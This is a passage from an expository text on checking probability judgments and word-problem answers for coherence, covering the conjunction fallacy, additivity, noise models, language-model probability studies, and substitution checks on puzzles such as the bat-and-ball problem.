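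The phrase "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" was added to stop participants from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement". It reduced the error rate from 82 to 57 percent, which suggests that misreading explains some of the errors but not most of them. But Tversky and Kahneman suspected that some participants took the new phrase as a hint that Linda was a mild feminist.

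Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". With a $10 prize for a correct bet, 56 percent still chose feminist bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer see the drop from 89 percent as support for their view, and it may well be, but their account of "probable" doesn't explain the 56 percent. Sides and colleagues later combined bets with clearly worded conjunctions and found that people made the error as often as under ordinary probability instructions.

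The dice bet is weaker evidence than it looks. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite the suggestion that students may have ignored the order and thought they were betting on the number of each color. The longer sequence would then be the better bet, because two greens in six rolls have a probability of 0.082, compared with 0.041 for one green in five. But when the original researchers showed 88 other students an argument for each option, 76 percent accepted the argument that the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does.

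Tentori, Bonini and Osherson directly tested how people read "and" in problems like Linda's. Most took it to mean that both things were true, whether the question was about probabilities or frequencies. People who read it this way still committed the fallacy.

### An experiment planned by both sides

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test the wording together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In an earlier study, Kahneman and Tversky had asked separate groups how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and active feminists", and the estimates were higher for the second phrase. Hertwig argued that "and" can mean "or". If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you don't mean only the friends who are also colleagues. When he repeated the study, 30 percent of the people who saw "bank tellers and active feminists" asked which meaning he intended. He predicted that the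 effect would disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*) ran three experiments in which each participant saw only one of the key phrases. The average group had 108 people in the first experiment, 96 in the second and 40 in the third. The experiments differed in how many unrelated descriptions, or fillers, the participants judged. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*) registered their plan before collecting data and repeated the test online with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates per 100 women like Linda.

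| Phrase | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no fillers) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) | Replication (no fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

In the first experiment, both phrases produced estimates well above the one for bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Without fillers, the effect disappeared for Hertwig's phrase, as he had predicted. Kahneman suspected that a filler encourages people to compare descriptions by resemblance, while a description on its own encourages analysis. The effect came back with five fillers, and neither man gave up his position.

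If everyone in the first experiment had read "and" as "or" and answered coherently, the average would have been at least 58.1, not 39.9, because the women who are feminists or bank tellers include all the feminists. A mixture of coherent readers could produce 39.9, but only if at least 26 percent read "and" as "or". That minimum assumes those readers gave the highest coherent average, 58.1 + 24.6 = 82.7, and everyone else gave the highest coherent average for "both", 24.6. Twenty-six percent isn't far-fetched, given how many people asked Hertwig what he meant, but the phrase he chose to prevent that reading produced an average of 40.2 in the same experiment.

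The replication is also evidence against explaining the error by the ambiguity of "and". It used no fillers, and the estimates for both phrases were about twice the estimate for bank tellers and did not differ significantly from each other. The effect is not universal, however. In the same replication, the average estimates for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, were consistent with the rule. Out of 100 people like him, the average estimates were 18.4 Republicans and 15.2 Republicans who were also artists.

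These results suggest that the wording of the original Linda problem inflates the error rate but doesn't account for all the errors. Someone who ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller" may have misunderstood the question, so anyone using the problem as a check should repeat it with a bet or clearer wording. Random noise in judgment can also make people rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts when the two probabilities are close.

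### Errors that satisfy the rule

Someone who gives Linda a 0.6 probability of being a bank teller, 0.8 of being a feminist and 0.5 of being both passes the check, because the first two answers allow anything from 0.4 to 0.6 for the third. But 0.6 is far too high for bank teller, since few people of any description have that job, and 0.5 is far too high for feminist bank teller. The check only compares the answers with each other, so it cannot detect that all of them are too high.

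The estimates for James pass too, but they imply that 15.2 of every 18.4 Republicans like James, or 83 percent, are artists. A separate group estimated that only 36 percent of all people like James are artists. Together, the estimates imply that being a Republican makes someone like James more than twice as likely to be an artist, which is coherent but hard to believe.

Tversky and Kahneman regarded violations of the conjunction rule as an extreme symptom of a more common error, overestimating whatever is representative or easy to bring to mind. They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group gave a median of 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, which include all the "ing" words. Lowering the ratio of the first estimate to the second by a factor of about three would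 remove the contradiction. But if only half of the words with "n" in that position end in "ing", correcting the ratio would mean lowering it by a factor of about six. A person whose estimates were off by less than a factor of three might not have broken the rule.

### Language models

A language model that solves the Linda problem may be applying the conjunction rule or repeating a solution from its training data. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, describe an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched or outperformed people on psychological tasks but did much worse after small changes to the wording, probably because it had seen the originals in training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models 12 tasks, including the Linda problem, ten times each. Across all the tasks, GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning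 69 percent of the time. Most of the models' wrong answers differed from the ones people tend to give, so a model can fail these puzzles without making the intuitive error.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, avoided familiar puzzles by asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of possible events in 2025, such as rain and cold weather on a random day in England. The models estimated the probability of each event and of combinations such as both events or either one. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted these estimates in ways that should give zero. The results often differed from zero in the same pattern as people's answers, though by less for larger models. They can differ from zero even when every conjunction is rated less probable than its parts, so they don't measure how often the models committed the conjunction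 fallacy.

Some items in the October 2026 study *Latent Coherence* use claims that are true only if several smaller claims are all true. Invented names replace the real ones so that models cannot answer from memory. In separate sessions, a model estimates the probability of the whole claim and the probabilities needed to calculate that probability from a hidden fact, such as whether one of the smaller claims is true. The direct estimate should match the calculated one.

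On items that stated all the numbers needed, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct estimates for whole claims were higher than its own calculations, by an average of about 5 percentage points for probabilities near 50 percent. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed a similar gap on items that described the evidence in words. We would expect both results if the models overestimate conjunctions. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct estimates on the verbal items were about 8 points lower than its calculations, so not all language models err in the same direction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps below 2 points over all the items that required inferring a hidden fact, many of which had no conjunctions.

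These gaps don't necessarily break the conjunction rule. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.35 when its other answers imply 0.30, the estimate is too high but can still be well below the probability of each part of the claim. *Latent Coherence* also doesn't compare familiar puzzles with disguised versions, so it can't show how much a model's success on the Linda problem depends on memory.

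A tester could make that comparison by giving a model the original problem and new problems with the same structure but different people, jobs and wording. Asking about the conjunction and its parts in separate sessions would prevent the model from just choosing the shorter statement. The tester could also ask whether Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller or a bank teller who is not a feminist. Those options exclude each other, so the conjunction rule doesn't favor either, and Linda's description favors the first. A model that picks the second and cites the conjunction fallacy is probably recalling the famous puzzle without checking whether the rule applies.

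## Additivity: complements, partitions and unions

The conjunction rule only sets limits on an answer, but the additivity rules are equations, so the other answers determine its exact value. The three additivity rules are the complement rule, the addition rule for "A or B" (also called the union rule), and the rule that the probabilities in a partition sum to 1. A partition is a set of alternatives of which exactly one must be true.

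Coherent answers pass all three checks, but incoherent answers may pass some and fail others. Suppose someone gives each of three runners a 0.4 chance of winning a race and a 0.6 chance of losing it. These answers pass the complement check, because each runner's two chances sum to 1, but they fail the partition check, because the three chances of winning sum to 1.2.

### Support theory

People's judgments often follow the same pattern as the runner example. In one experiment, people judged the probability that a death in the United States was due to cancer (18 percent), a heart attack (22 percent) or some other natural cause (33 percent). These sum to 73 percent, but another group put the probability of any natural cause at only 58 percent. Psychologists call this subadditivity. It mostly disappears with only two alternatives, as judgments of an event and its complement sum to about 1 on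 average.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposed an explanation for both findings. They argued that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgments. Each description has some support, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). The judged probability of B as opposed to A is s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the two always sum to 1.

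With three alternatives, the vague description "one of the others" brings less to mind than naming them would. In the race, suppose each named runner has a support of 1, but "one of the other two" has a support of 1.5 instead of 2. Each runner's judged chance of winning is then 1/2.5 = 0.4, and the judged chance of losing is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, as in the example above.

The theory also predicts that spelling out what a description includes will raise its judged probability, so "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" should seem more likely than "a natural cause". Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed this and found that subadditivity was weaker when people estimated frequencies. In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to allow even a spelled-out "cancer or a heart attack" to get less support than the total for its two parts judged separately.

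### Errors that cancel

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain the same sums without the concept of support. In their model, people estimate an event's probability by counting how many of their memories include it, but they misread each memory with a small probability d. Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 30 of them rainy, and d is 0.1. On average they count 27 of the rainy days and mistake 7 of the 70 dry days for rainy ones, so they estimate 0.34 instead of 0.30.

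In general, if the correct probability is P, the average judgment is P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d, or (1 − 2d)P + d. This pulls average judgments toward one half, so they are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

We can use this to predict how far any additivity check will be off. Write the check as c₁P(E₁) + c₂P(E₂) + … = c₀, where the c's are fixed numbers. Replacing each probability with its average judgment changes the left side to (1 − 2d)c₀ + d(c₁ + c₂ + …). Subtracting c₀ gives the expected discrepancy:

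d × (c₁ + c₂ + … − 2c₀)

The discrepancy is zero for complements because the coefficients sum to 2 and c₀ is 1. It is also zero for the union rule written as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. For a partition into n alternatives, it is (n − 2)d. The table uses d = 0.1.

| Check | Correct probabilities | Average judgments | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 | 0.34 + 0.66 = 1 | 0 |
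| Union | 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0 | 0.50 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.66 = 0 | 0 |
| Partition into three | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1 | 0.50 + 0.34 + 0.26 = 1.10 | 0.1 |
| Partition into ten | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 | 0.8 |

Most of the judgments in the complement and union rows are wrong, but their errors cancel, so neither check can detect the distortion, no matter how many people take part. A partition into three reveals the distortion, and a partition into ten makes it obvious. In the experiment on causes of death, the expected gap between the parts and the whole is 2d, so a gap of 15 percentage points would mean d is 0.075.

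The formula only describes averages. One person's answers on one occasion also vary at random, and this variation can break any of the rules.

### Weather in Ireland

Costello and Watts tested the model by asking people about the weather on a random day in Ireland. In one experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold". On a scale from 0 to 100, the average of P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) was 0.66, close to the model's prediction of zero. The same people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49 percent of cases.

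In a second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of events. This time they also estimated the probability of each event happening without the other, so the researchers could calculate eight sums that should each be zero if the answers are coherent.

| | Sum of judgments | Predicted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −3.90 |
| Y | P(A) + P(B without A) − P(B) − P(A without B) | 0 | 3.82 |
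| Z1 | P(A) + P(B without A) − P(A or B) | d | 25.37 |
| Z2 | P(B) + P(A without B) − P(A or B) | d | 22.51 |
| Z3 | P(A without B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d | 26.50 |
| Z4 | P(B without A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d | 26.23 |
| Z5 | P(A without B) + P(B without A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d | 48.74 |
| Z6 | P(A without B) + P(B without A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d | 52.72 |

The averages cluster near 0, 25 and 50, as they should if d is about 0.25. A tester who calculated only X would have concluded that these students were nearly coherent, while one who calculated only Z6 would have found them badly incoherent.

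The table itself contains a mistake that we can find without labels. Z2 + Z4 must equal Z5 whatever the students answered, because P(B) cancels, and 22.51 + 26.23 is 48.74, as it should be. Z1 + Z3 must also equal Z5, but 25.37 + 26.50 is 51.87. Z3 and Z4 add up to Z6 almost exactly, so the wrong figure is probably Z1, which should be about 22.24. Y must equal Z1 − Z2, so it should be about −0.27 instead of 3.82. Costello and Watts combine X and Y and report an average of −0.01, but with these corrections it would be about −2.1. That is still very small compared with 25 or 50, so the main pattern holds. However, X does seem to differ from zero, because its average is more than three standard errors away if we treat its 594 values as independent.

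Costello and Watts argue that people must be following probability theory underneath the noise, because mental shortcuts would have no reason to produce errors that cancel across four separate judgments. But Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who gave the same answer to every question would show a similar pattern. A student who always answered 50 would score 0 on X and Y, 50 on Z1 to Z4, and 100 on Z5 and Z6. The cancellation is good evidence that judgments are pulled toward the middle, but much weaker evidence about how people make them.

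The noise model also can't explain one of support theory's main findings, that spelling out the parts of an event makes it seem more likely. In the model, two descriptions of the same event pick out the same memories, so the average judgment should be the same for both.

### The Bayesian sampler

In 2020, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed the Bayesian sampler as a rival to the noise model. In this account, people read their memories correctly but recall only a small sample of them. Because small samples can mislead, they adjust their estimate toward one half before answering.

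If x of N remembered cases include the event, the person answers (x + β) / (N + 2β). This is the same as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happened and β in which it didn't. With N = 8 and β = 1, someone who remembers rain on 3 of 8 days answers 4/10 instead of 3/8. The average answer over many samples is (NP + β) / (N + 2β). With d = β / (N + 2β), this becomes (1 − 2d)P + d, which is the same formula as in the noise model, so no additivity check on average judgments can distinguish the two accounts.

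Costello and Watts's model predicts that repeated answers have the same variance for every event, while the sampler predicts that the variance is greatest for events with a probability near one half. Zhu and Griffiths cite studies in which people's repeated judgments varied most near one half, which fits the sampler better. But a noise model in which people read only a random sample of their memories would also predict this.

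Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested language models on the same eight sums, and again the average discrepancy depended on how many more probabilities were added than subtracted. The models' repeated answers also varied most near one half, and the larger models varied less. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word may amount to a hidden form of Bayesian inference, which would make the models resemble the sampler. Their derivation assumes that word order doesn't matter, which they admit may not hold for individual words. They also acknowledge that the results don't rule out the noise model. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

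### Ten linked questions for Jev and Qwen

In September 2026, Keyi Li, Yihao He and Quanyi Li published a more detailed test in *Beyond Calibration*. They compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. The test had 160 items, each with three possible labels. For 100 items, each model had to decide whether one sentence made another definitely true, definitely false or neither. For the other 60, it had to decide whether passages about a medical research question supported "yes", "no" or "maybe".

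The researchers asked the model ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels X, they asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. The remaining question was a choice among all three. Every question stated that exactly one label applied, so the options could not reasonably be read as overlapping or incomplete.

They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, by reading off the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word and by asking it to write down a probability.

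| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average miss when "is X" and "is not X" should sum to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of "is X" and "is not X" | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs that missed by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both answers above 0.5, out of 480 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both answers below 0.5, out of 480 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
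| Average sum for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev came closest to satisfying the complement rule, but random variation alone can't explain its misses. The researchers asked Jev every question twice, and its two answers differed by 0.012 on average. A coherent system with this much variation would miss by about 0.013, roughly a fifth of Jev's actual miss. Qwen's next-word answers varied even less, and a coherent system with that much variation would miss by 0.006.

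Confidence could also have distorted the comparison, since a system that gives answers near 0 and 1 has less room to miss. The researchers therefore looked at the 253 pairs for which Jev and Qwen gave similar probabilities to "is X". Jev missed by 0.028 on these and Qwen's next-word answers by 0.257, so the gap was as large as before. The gap also wasn't due to confusing double negatives such as "not contradiction", because it grew when the researchers left out the two labels that produce them.

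The three kinds of yes-or-no question show where the errors come from. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, coherent answers to "is X" must average 1/3, and those to the other two kinds must average 2/3. The table compares the actual averages with those the noise model predicts for d = 0.14, the amount by which Jev's three-label sum exceeds 1.

| Question | Coherent average | Noise model, d = 0.14 | Jev | Qwen, next word |
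|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it X? | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.238 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.435 |
| Is it not X? | 0.667 | 0.620 | 0.674 | 0.498 |

We chose d to make the noise model match Jev's answers to "is it X?", but the model also closely predicts its answers to "is it one of the other two?", which we did not use to choose d. The two answers sum to 1.004 on average, so Jev would seem to have almost no bias by this complement check, even though its three-label sum is 0.14 too high.

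The noise model still doesn't explain Jev well. It predicts the same average for "not X" as for "one of the other two", since they are the same event, but Jev's averages differ by 0.05. With d at 0.14, no average judgment could fall below 0.14 or rise above 0.86, yet Jev gave some answers of 0.1 or less and 0.9 or more, with little variation between repeats. Its complement misses were also larger when it was unsure. They averaged 0.142 when its "is X" answer was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

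Support theory doesn't fit well either. Jev's three-label sums are too high, as the theory predicts for people, but spelling out "one of the other two" instead of writing "not X" lowered its answers. The longer wording also lowered Qwen's answers, and Qwen's three-label sums were too low.

Qwen's next-word answers leaned toward "no" on every kind of question. When the label was "entailment", meaning that one sentence made the other definitely true, it gave average probabilities of 0.11 to "is entailment" and 0.42 to "is not entailment", which should sum to 1. Its errors were about as large for confident answers as for uncertain ones. When it wrote out its probabilities, 70 percent were either 0.05 or 0.95. Most pairs then summed to about 1, but those that didn't were often far off. The same model can therefore seem too reluctant or too willing to say "yes", depending on how a tester obtains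 its probabilities.

The study used only one wording for each kind of question. "Not X" and "one of the other two" describe the same event, but Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its error on the complement rule. Some of that error may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording. The researchers also ran Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They cite another study in which GPT-5's answers to complementary questions summed almost exactly to 1. That is a good result, but a pull toward one half would not change the sum, so a partition into several alternatives would be a tougher test.

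### The birthday problem

A well-chosen additivity check can also expose an intuitive error in the birthday problem, which asks for the probability that at least two of 23 people in a room share a birthday. If all 365 days are equally likely and the birthdays are independent, a tempting answer is about 0.06, which is actually the probability that a particular person shares a birthday with at least one of the other 22.

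Someone might say that the probability of a shared birthday among 23 people is 0.06, and agree that any particular pair has a 1/365 chance of sharing one. There are 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair matches must be between the probability for a single pair, 1/365 ≈ 0.003, and the sum for all the pairs, 253/365 ≈ 0.69. The answer of 0.06 is within these bounds. It also passes the complement check if the person gives 0.94 as the probability that nobody shares a birthday.

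We can catch the error by calculating how often two pairs match at once. The probability that any two given pairs both match is 1/365 × 1/365 = 1/133,225. This holds even if the pairs have a person in common, because all three people must then share a birthday. There are 253 × 252 / 2 = 31,878 ways to choose two pairs.

The union rule extends to more than two events through a method called inclusion-exclusion, which alternately adds and subtracts the overlaps. Stopping after the first subtraction gives a lower limit:

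P(at least one match) ≥ 253/365 − 31,878/133,225 ≈ 0.693 − 0.239 = 0.454

To see why this is a lower limit, suppose k pairs match in a room. The calculation counts that room k times, then subtracts 1 for each of the k(k − 1)/2 ways to choose two matching pairs. The result is 0 if there are no matches, 1 if there are one or two, and 0 or less if there are more. Since the result is never more than 1 for a room with a match and is 0 for a room without one, its average can't exceed the probability of a match.

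An answer of 0.06 therefore contradicts the other two answers, which follow directly from the assumptions about birthdays. Claiming that matches come in large clusters, with none in most rooms and many in a few, would not remove the contradiction, because two pairs would then match together far more often than 1 time in 133,225. Adding the overlaps of three pairs gives an upper limit of about 0.52, and the exact probability is 0.507.

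## Putting an answer back into a word problem

The check that caught the wrong answer to the birthday problem worked only because the solver accepted two other probabilities. Many word problems need no extra answers, because the text states a number that the right answer has to reproduce. The substitution check uses that number to test a single answer by itself:

1. List every condition in the problem, in the problem's own words.
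2. Assume that the proposed answer is right.
3. Use the answer and all but one of the conditions to work out the quantity in the remaining condition.
4. Compare the result with the value in the text.

In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20 instead of $1.10, so 10 cents is wrong. The check can also start from the total and test the difference, but it has to use both conditions. Someone who only adds $1.00 and 10 cents to get $1.10 has tested the total but not the difference, and will miss the error.

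A correct answer by definition makes every condition in the problem true, so an answer that fails any condition is wrong. If only one value satisfies all the conditions, an answer that passes must be right. Coherence checks on probabilities can rarely prove an answer right, because many different sets of answers can be coherent.

A condition is necessary if every correct answer meets it, and sufficient if only correct answers meet it. Both conditions in the bat-and-ball problem are necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. If the ball costs 10 cents, a $1.00 bat gives the right total but the wrong difference, and a $1.10 bat gives the right difference but the wrong total.

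### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Frederick called his three-question test the Cognitive Reflection Test. The tempting answers to its widget and lily-pad questions also fail when put back into the problems.

In the widget problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the solver must find how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget. In 100 minutes, each machine would make 20 widgets, and 100 machines would make 2,000 instead of 100, so "100 minutes" is wrong. The right answer is 5 minutes, in which each of the 100 machines makes one widget.

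The lily pads double in area every day and cover the lake on day 48. If they covered half the lake on day 24, they would cover all of it on day 25. By day 48, at the same rate, they would cover an area more than 8 million times the size of the lake. The correct answer for half coverage is day 47.

These checks take only a few steps of arithmetic, but 33 percent of Frederick's respondents got none of the three questions right and only 17 percent got all three right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest scores, only 48 percent did. In the meta-analysis cited in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, 40 percent of people solved the widget problem, 48 percent solved the lily-pad problem, and 32 percent solved the bat and ball problem.

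Frederick argues that noticing the error in the bat-and-ball problem is practically the same as solving it, because nearly everyone who doesn't answer 10 cents answers 5 cents. One reason may be that the error in the total shows how to correct the answer. Each extra cent on the ball also adds a cent to the bat, raising the total by 2 cents. An answer of 10 cents makes the total 10 cents too high, so the ball must be 5 cents cheaper. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes a participant in an interview study who began with 10 cents and then objected that "this cannot be true as it does not sum up to €1.10".

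### Conditions that the text leaves out

Some problems rely on a definition or a fact that the text doesn't state, and the checker has to supply it.

Suppose a driver goes to a town at 30 miles per hour and returns along the same road at 60. What is the average speed for the whole trip? The intuitive answer is 45. To test it, the checker uses the definition of average speed, total distance divided by total time. The problem doesn't give the distance, but the checker can choose one, such as 60 miles each way. The trip out then takes two hours and the return takes one. At an average of 45 miles per hour, the driver would cover 135 miles in those three hours, but the round trip is only 120 miles.

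Testing one distance is enough to reject 45, because the answer is supposed to hold for any distance. Confirming the right answer, 40, takes some algebra. If the town is d miles away, the trip takes d/30 + d/60 = d/20 hours, and a driver who averages 40 miles per hour covers 2d miles in that time, which is the length of the round trip. The answer 45 would be right if the driver had spent equal *times* at the two speeds.

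In the potato problem, a farmer has 100 kilograms of potatoes that are 99 percent water, and they dry until they are 98 percent water. How much do they weigh now? Many people say 98 kilograms, or close to it. The problem doesn't state that drying removes only water, so the potatoes still contain the 1 kilogram of solids they started with. If they weighed 98 kilograms and were 98 percent water, they would contain 1.96 kilograms of solids. The right answer is 50 kilograms, because 2 percent of 50 is 1.

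The text omits the condition that the amount of solids stays the same. Without it, an answer of 98 kilograms passes the check, because a pile of potatoes of any weight can be 98 percent water.

The table shows the check for all five problems, with x standing for the proposed answer.

| Problem | Quantity to work out | Tempting answer | Result | Value required | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
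| Bat and ball | Total price in cents: 100 + 2x | 10 | 120 | 110 | 5 |
| Widgets | Widgets made: 20x | 100 | 2,000 | 100 | 5 |
| Lily pads | Day the lake is covered: x + 1 | 24 | 25 | 48 | 47 |
| Average speed | Miles covered in three hours: 3x | 45 | 135 | 120 | 40 |
| Potatoes | Kilograms of solids: 0.02x | 98 | 1.96 | 1 | 50 |

Reading a condition too loosely can also let wrong answers pass. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes two people who thought the problem had several solutions. One suggested that the ball could cost 4 cents and the bat $1.06. That makes the bat $1.02 more expensive, which is acceptable only if "$1.00 more" means "at least $1.00 more". On that reading, any price for the ball up to 5 cents passes, so passing no longer proves that an answer is right. But the check still catches the intuitive answer of 10 cents, because the bat is then only 90 cents more expensive.

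### A test that is too weak

A snail at the bottom of a 10-meter well climbs 3 meters each day and slips back 2 meters each night. On which day does it get out? Dividing 10 meters by the net gain of 1 meter every 24 hours gives the intuitive but wrong answer, day 10.

The snail gets out on day 8, when it starts at 7 meters and climbs the last 3, and after that it has no reason to slip back. A natural check on the answer "day 10" is whether the snail is out by then. The answer passes, but so would day 9 or day 50, because the check only rules out answers that are too early.

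The answer must be the *first* day the snail gets out, so the checker also has to confirm that the snail was still in the well at the end of the day before. Day 10 fails this test because the snail was already out by day 9. On day 7 the snail starts at 6 meters and reaches only 9, so day 8 passes.

Checking the last digit of a multiplication has the same weakness. The product of 17 and 24 must end in 8, because 7 × 4 = 28. This rules out 406 but not 308, which is 100 less than the right answer.

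### Questions with nothing to substitute into

The check needs a number in the text to compare with. Questions that ask for a count, a best value or a probability often don't provide one.

Putting an answer back into the problem doesn't help with the question "How many squares are there on a chessboard?", because the text gives no total to check it against. The right answer is 204, which includes larger squares made up of several small ones, but the tempting answer is 64. Pointing to a single 2-by-2 square shows that 64 is too low, but it proves only that there are at least 65. Confirming 204 means counting the squares of every size, which is the same work as solving the problem.

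When a problem asks for a best value, an answer can obey every rule in the problem and still be wrong. Suppose four people need to cross a bridge at night, and they take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to cross. At most two can cross at a time, each pair walks at the slower person's speed, and someone has to carry their only flashlight on every crossing. What is the shortest time in which all four can cross?

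It seems obvious that the fastest person should escort each of the others and bring the flashlight back. This takes 10 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 19 minutes. Someone who checks the plan against the rules will find nothing wrong with it. But the group can do it in 17 minutes by sending the two slowest people across together:

| Crossing | Minutes |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 cross | 2 |
| 1 returns | 1 |
| 5 and 10 cross | 10 |
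| 2 returns | 2 |
| 1 and 2 cross | 2 |
| Total | 17 |

The faster plan proves that 19 is wrong, but checking again that it follows the rules doesn't prove that 17 is right. To prove that, the checker would have to rule out every plan that takes less time.

Probability questions have a similar problem. If someone tosses two fair coins, the probability of one head and one tail is 1/2. A reader might answer 1/3 by treating two heads, two tails, and one of each as equally likely. Putting 1/3 back into the question doesn't expose the error, because the question says only that the coins are fair and gives no result that 1/3 would contradict. Giving each of the three results a probability of 1/3 also passes the partition check.

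A checker can expose an intuitive error by asking a further question. Two fair coins both land heads with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and both land tails with the same probability, which leaves 1/2 for one of each. This tests whether several answers are consistent with each other. The answer "one half" to the Monty Hall problem is hard to check by putting it back into the problem, because the text doesn't state how often switching wins or how often anything else happens.

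### Equations that contradict the sentence

People often turn a word problem into an equation before solving it. If the equation is wrong, the solution can satisfy it and still be the wrong answer to the problem.

Clement's *Algebra word problem solutions* (1982) examined the best-known error of this kind. The task is to write an equation for the statement that a university has six times as many students as professors, using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. The correct equation is S = 6P. The typical wrong answer is 6S = P, which would mean that there are six times as many professors as students.

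Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott (1982) report in *Styles Of Thinking* that only 63 percent of engineering students got this problem right when Clement and colleagues gave it to them. Reversed equations made up about two thirds of the wrong answers. In another problem, for every four people who order cheesecake at a restaurant, five order strudel. Only 27 percent of the students wrote a correct equation, such as 5C = 4S, where C and S are the numbers of cheesecakes and strudels. The typical wrong answer was 4C = 5S.

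Suppose the university has 600 students and someone uses 6S = P to find the number of professors. They get 3,600, which satisfies the equation because 6 × 600 = 3,600. But putting 3,600 back into the original sentence shows that it is wrong, because 600 students are not six times as many as 3,600 professors. The right answer is 100.

A checker can also test the equation before using it by choosing numbers that fit the sentence. With 10 professors there should be 60 students. The equation S = 6P then gives 60 = 60, while 6S = P gives 360 = 10. One pair of numbers is enough to reject the reversed equation but not to confirm the right one, since S = P + 50 also holds for 60 students and 10 professors. A second pair, such as 120 students and 20 professors, rules out S = P + 50.

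Interviews with students pointed to two sources of the error. Some students copied the order of the words, so "six times as many students" became 6S and "professors" became P. Others understood that there were more students but used the letters as labels. They wrote 6S = P to mean that six students go with one professor, much as people write "12 inches = 1 foot". Someone who reads the equation this way can check it against the sentence and see no conflict. Substituting actual numbers, such as 60 students and 10 professors, exposes the error because 6 × 60 is not 10, regardless of how someone reads the letters.

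Ehrlich and colleagues found further evidence that many people who get the equation wrong understand the ratio. They gave 28 people with no programming experience a partial equation to complete. Sixty-eight percent completed it correctly when it was a ratio, in the form C/S = 4/5, but only 36 percent did when it was in the form 5C = 4S.

In another experiment, people who had taken at least one programming course worked on the cheesecake problem. Of those asked to write an equation, 43 percent got it right, compared with 78 percent of those asked to write a program that calculated the number of cheesecakes from the number of strudels. A program has to turn one number into another, so it is harder to treat the letters as labels. Ehrlich and colleagues also suggest that programming encourages people to look for errors and check their work with numbers. We can't tell from the experiment how much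 each of these helped.

Checking seems to matter for equations as well. *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation* (1983) reports that at least one in three college students is likely to reverse this type of equation when translating it from a sentence. In six studies, the main causes included haste and not thinking to check the equation.

A single word can cause a similar mistake in ordinary arithmetic. The Psychonomic Society's *Problems with word problems* describes a question that asks for the cost of 5 gallons of gas at Chevron, given that gas costs $1.13 a gallon at ARCO, which is 5 cents less than at Chevron. The word "less" suggests subtraction, which gives $1.08 a gallon and a wrong total of $5.40. College students were 16 times more likely to make an error on this version than on one that said Chevron's gas cost 5 cents *more*.

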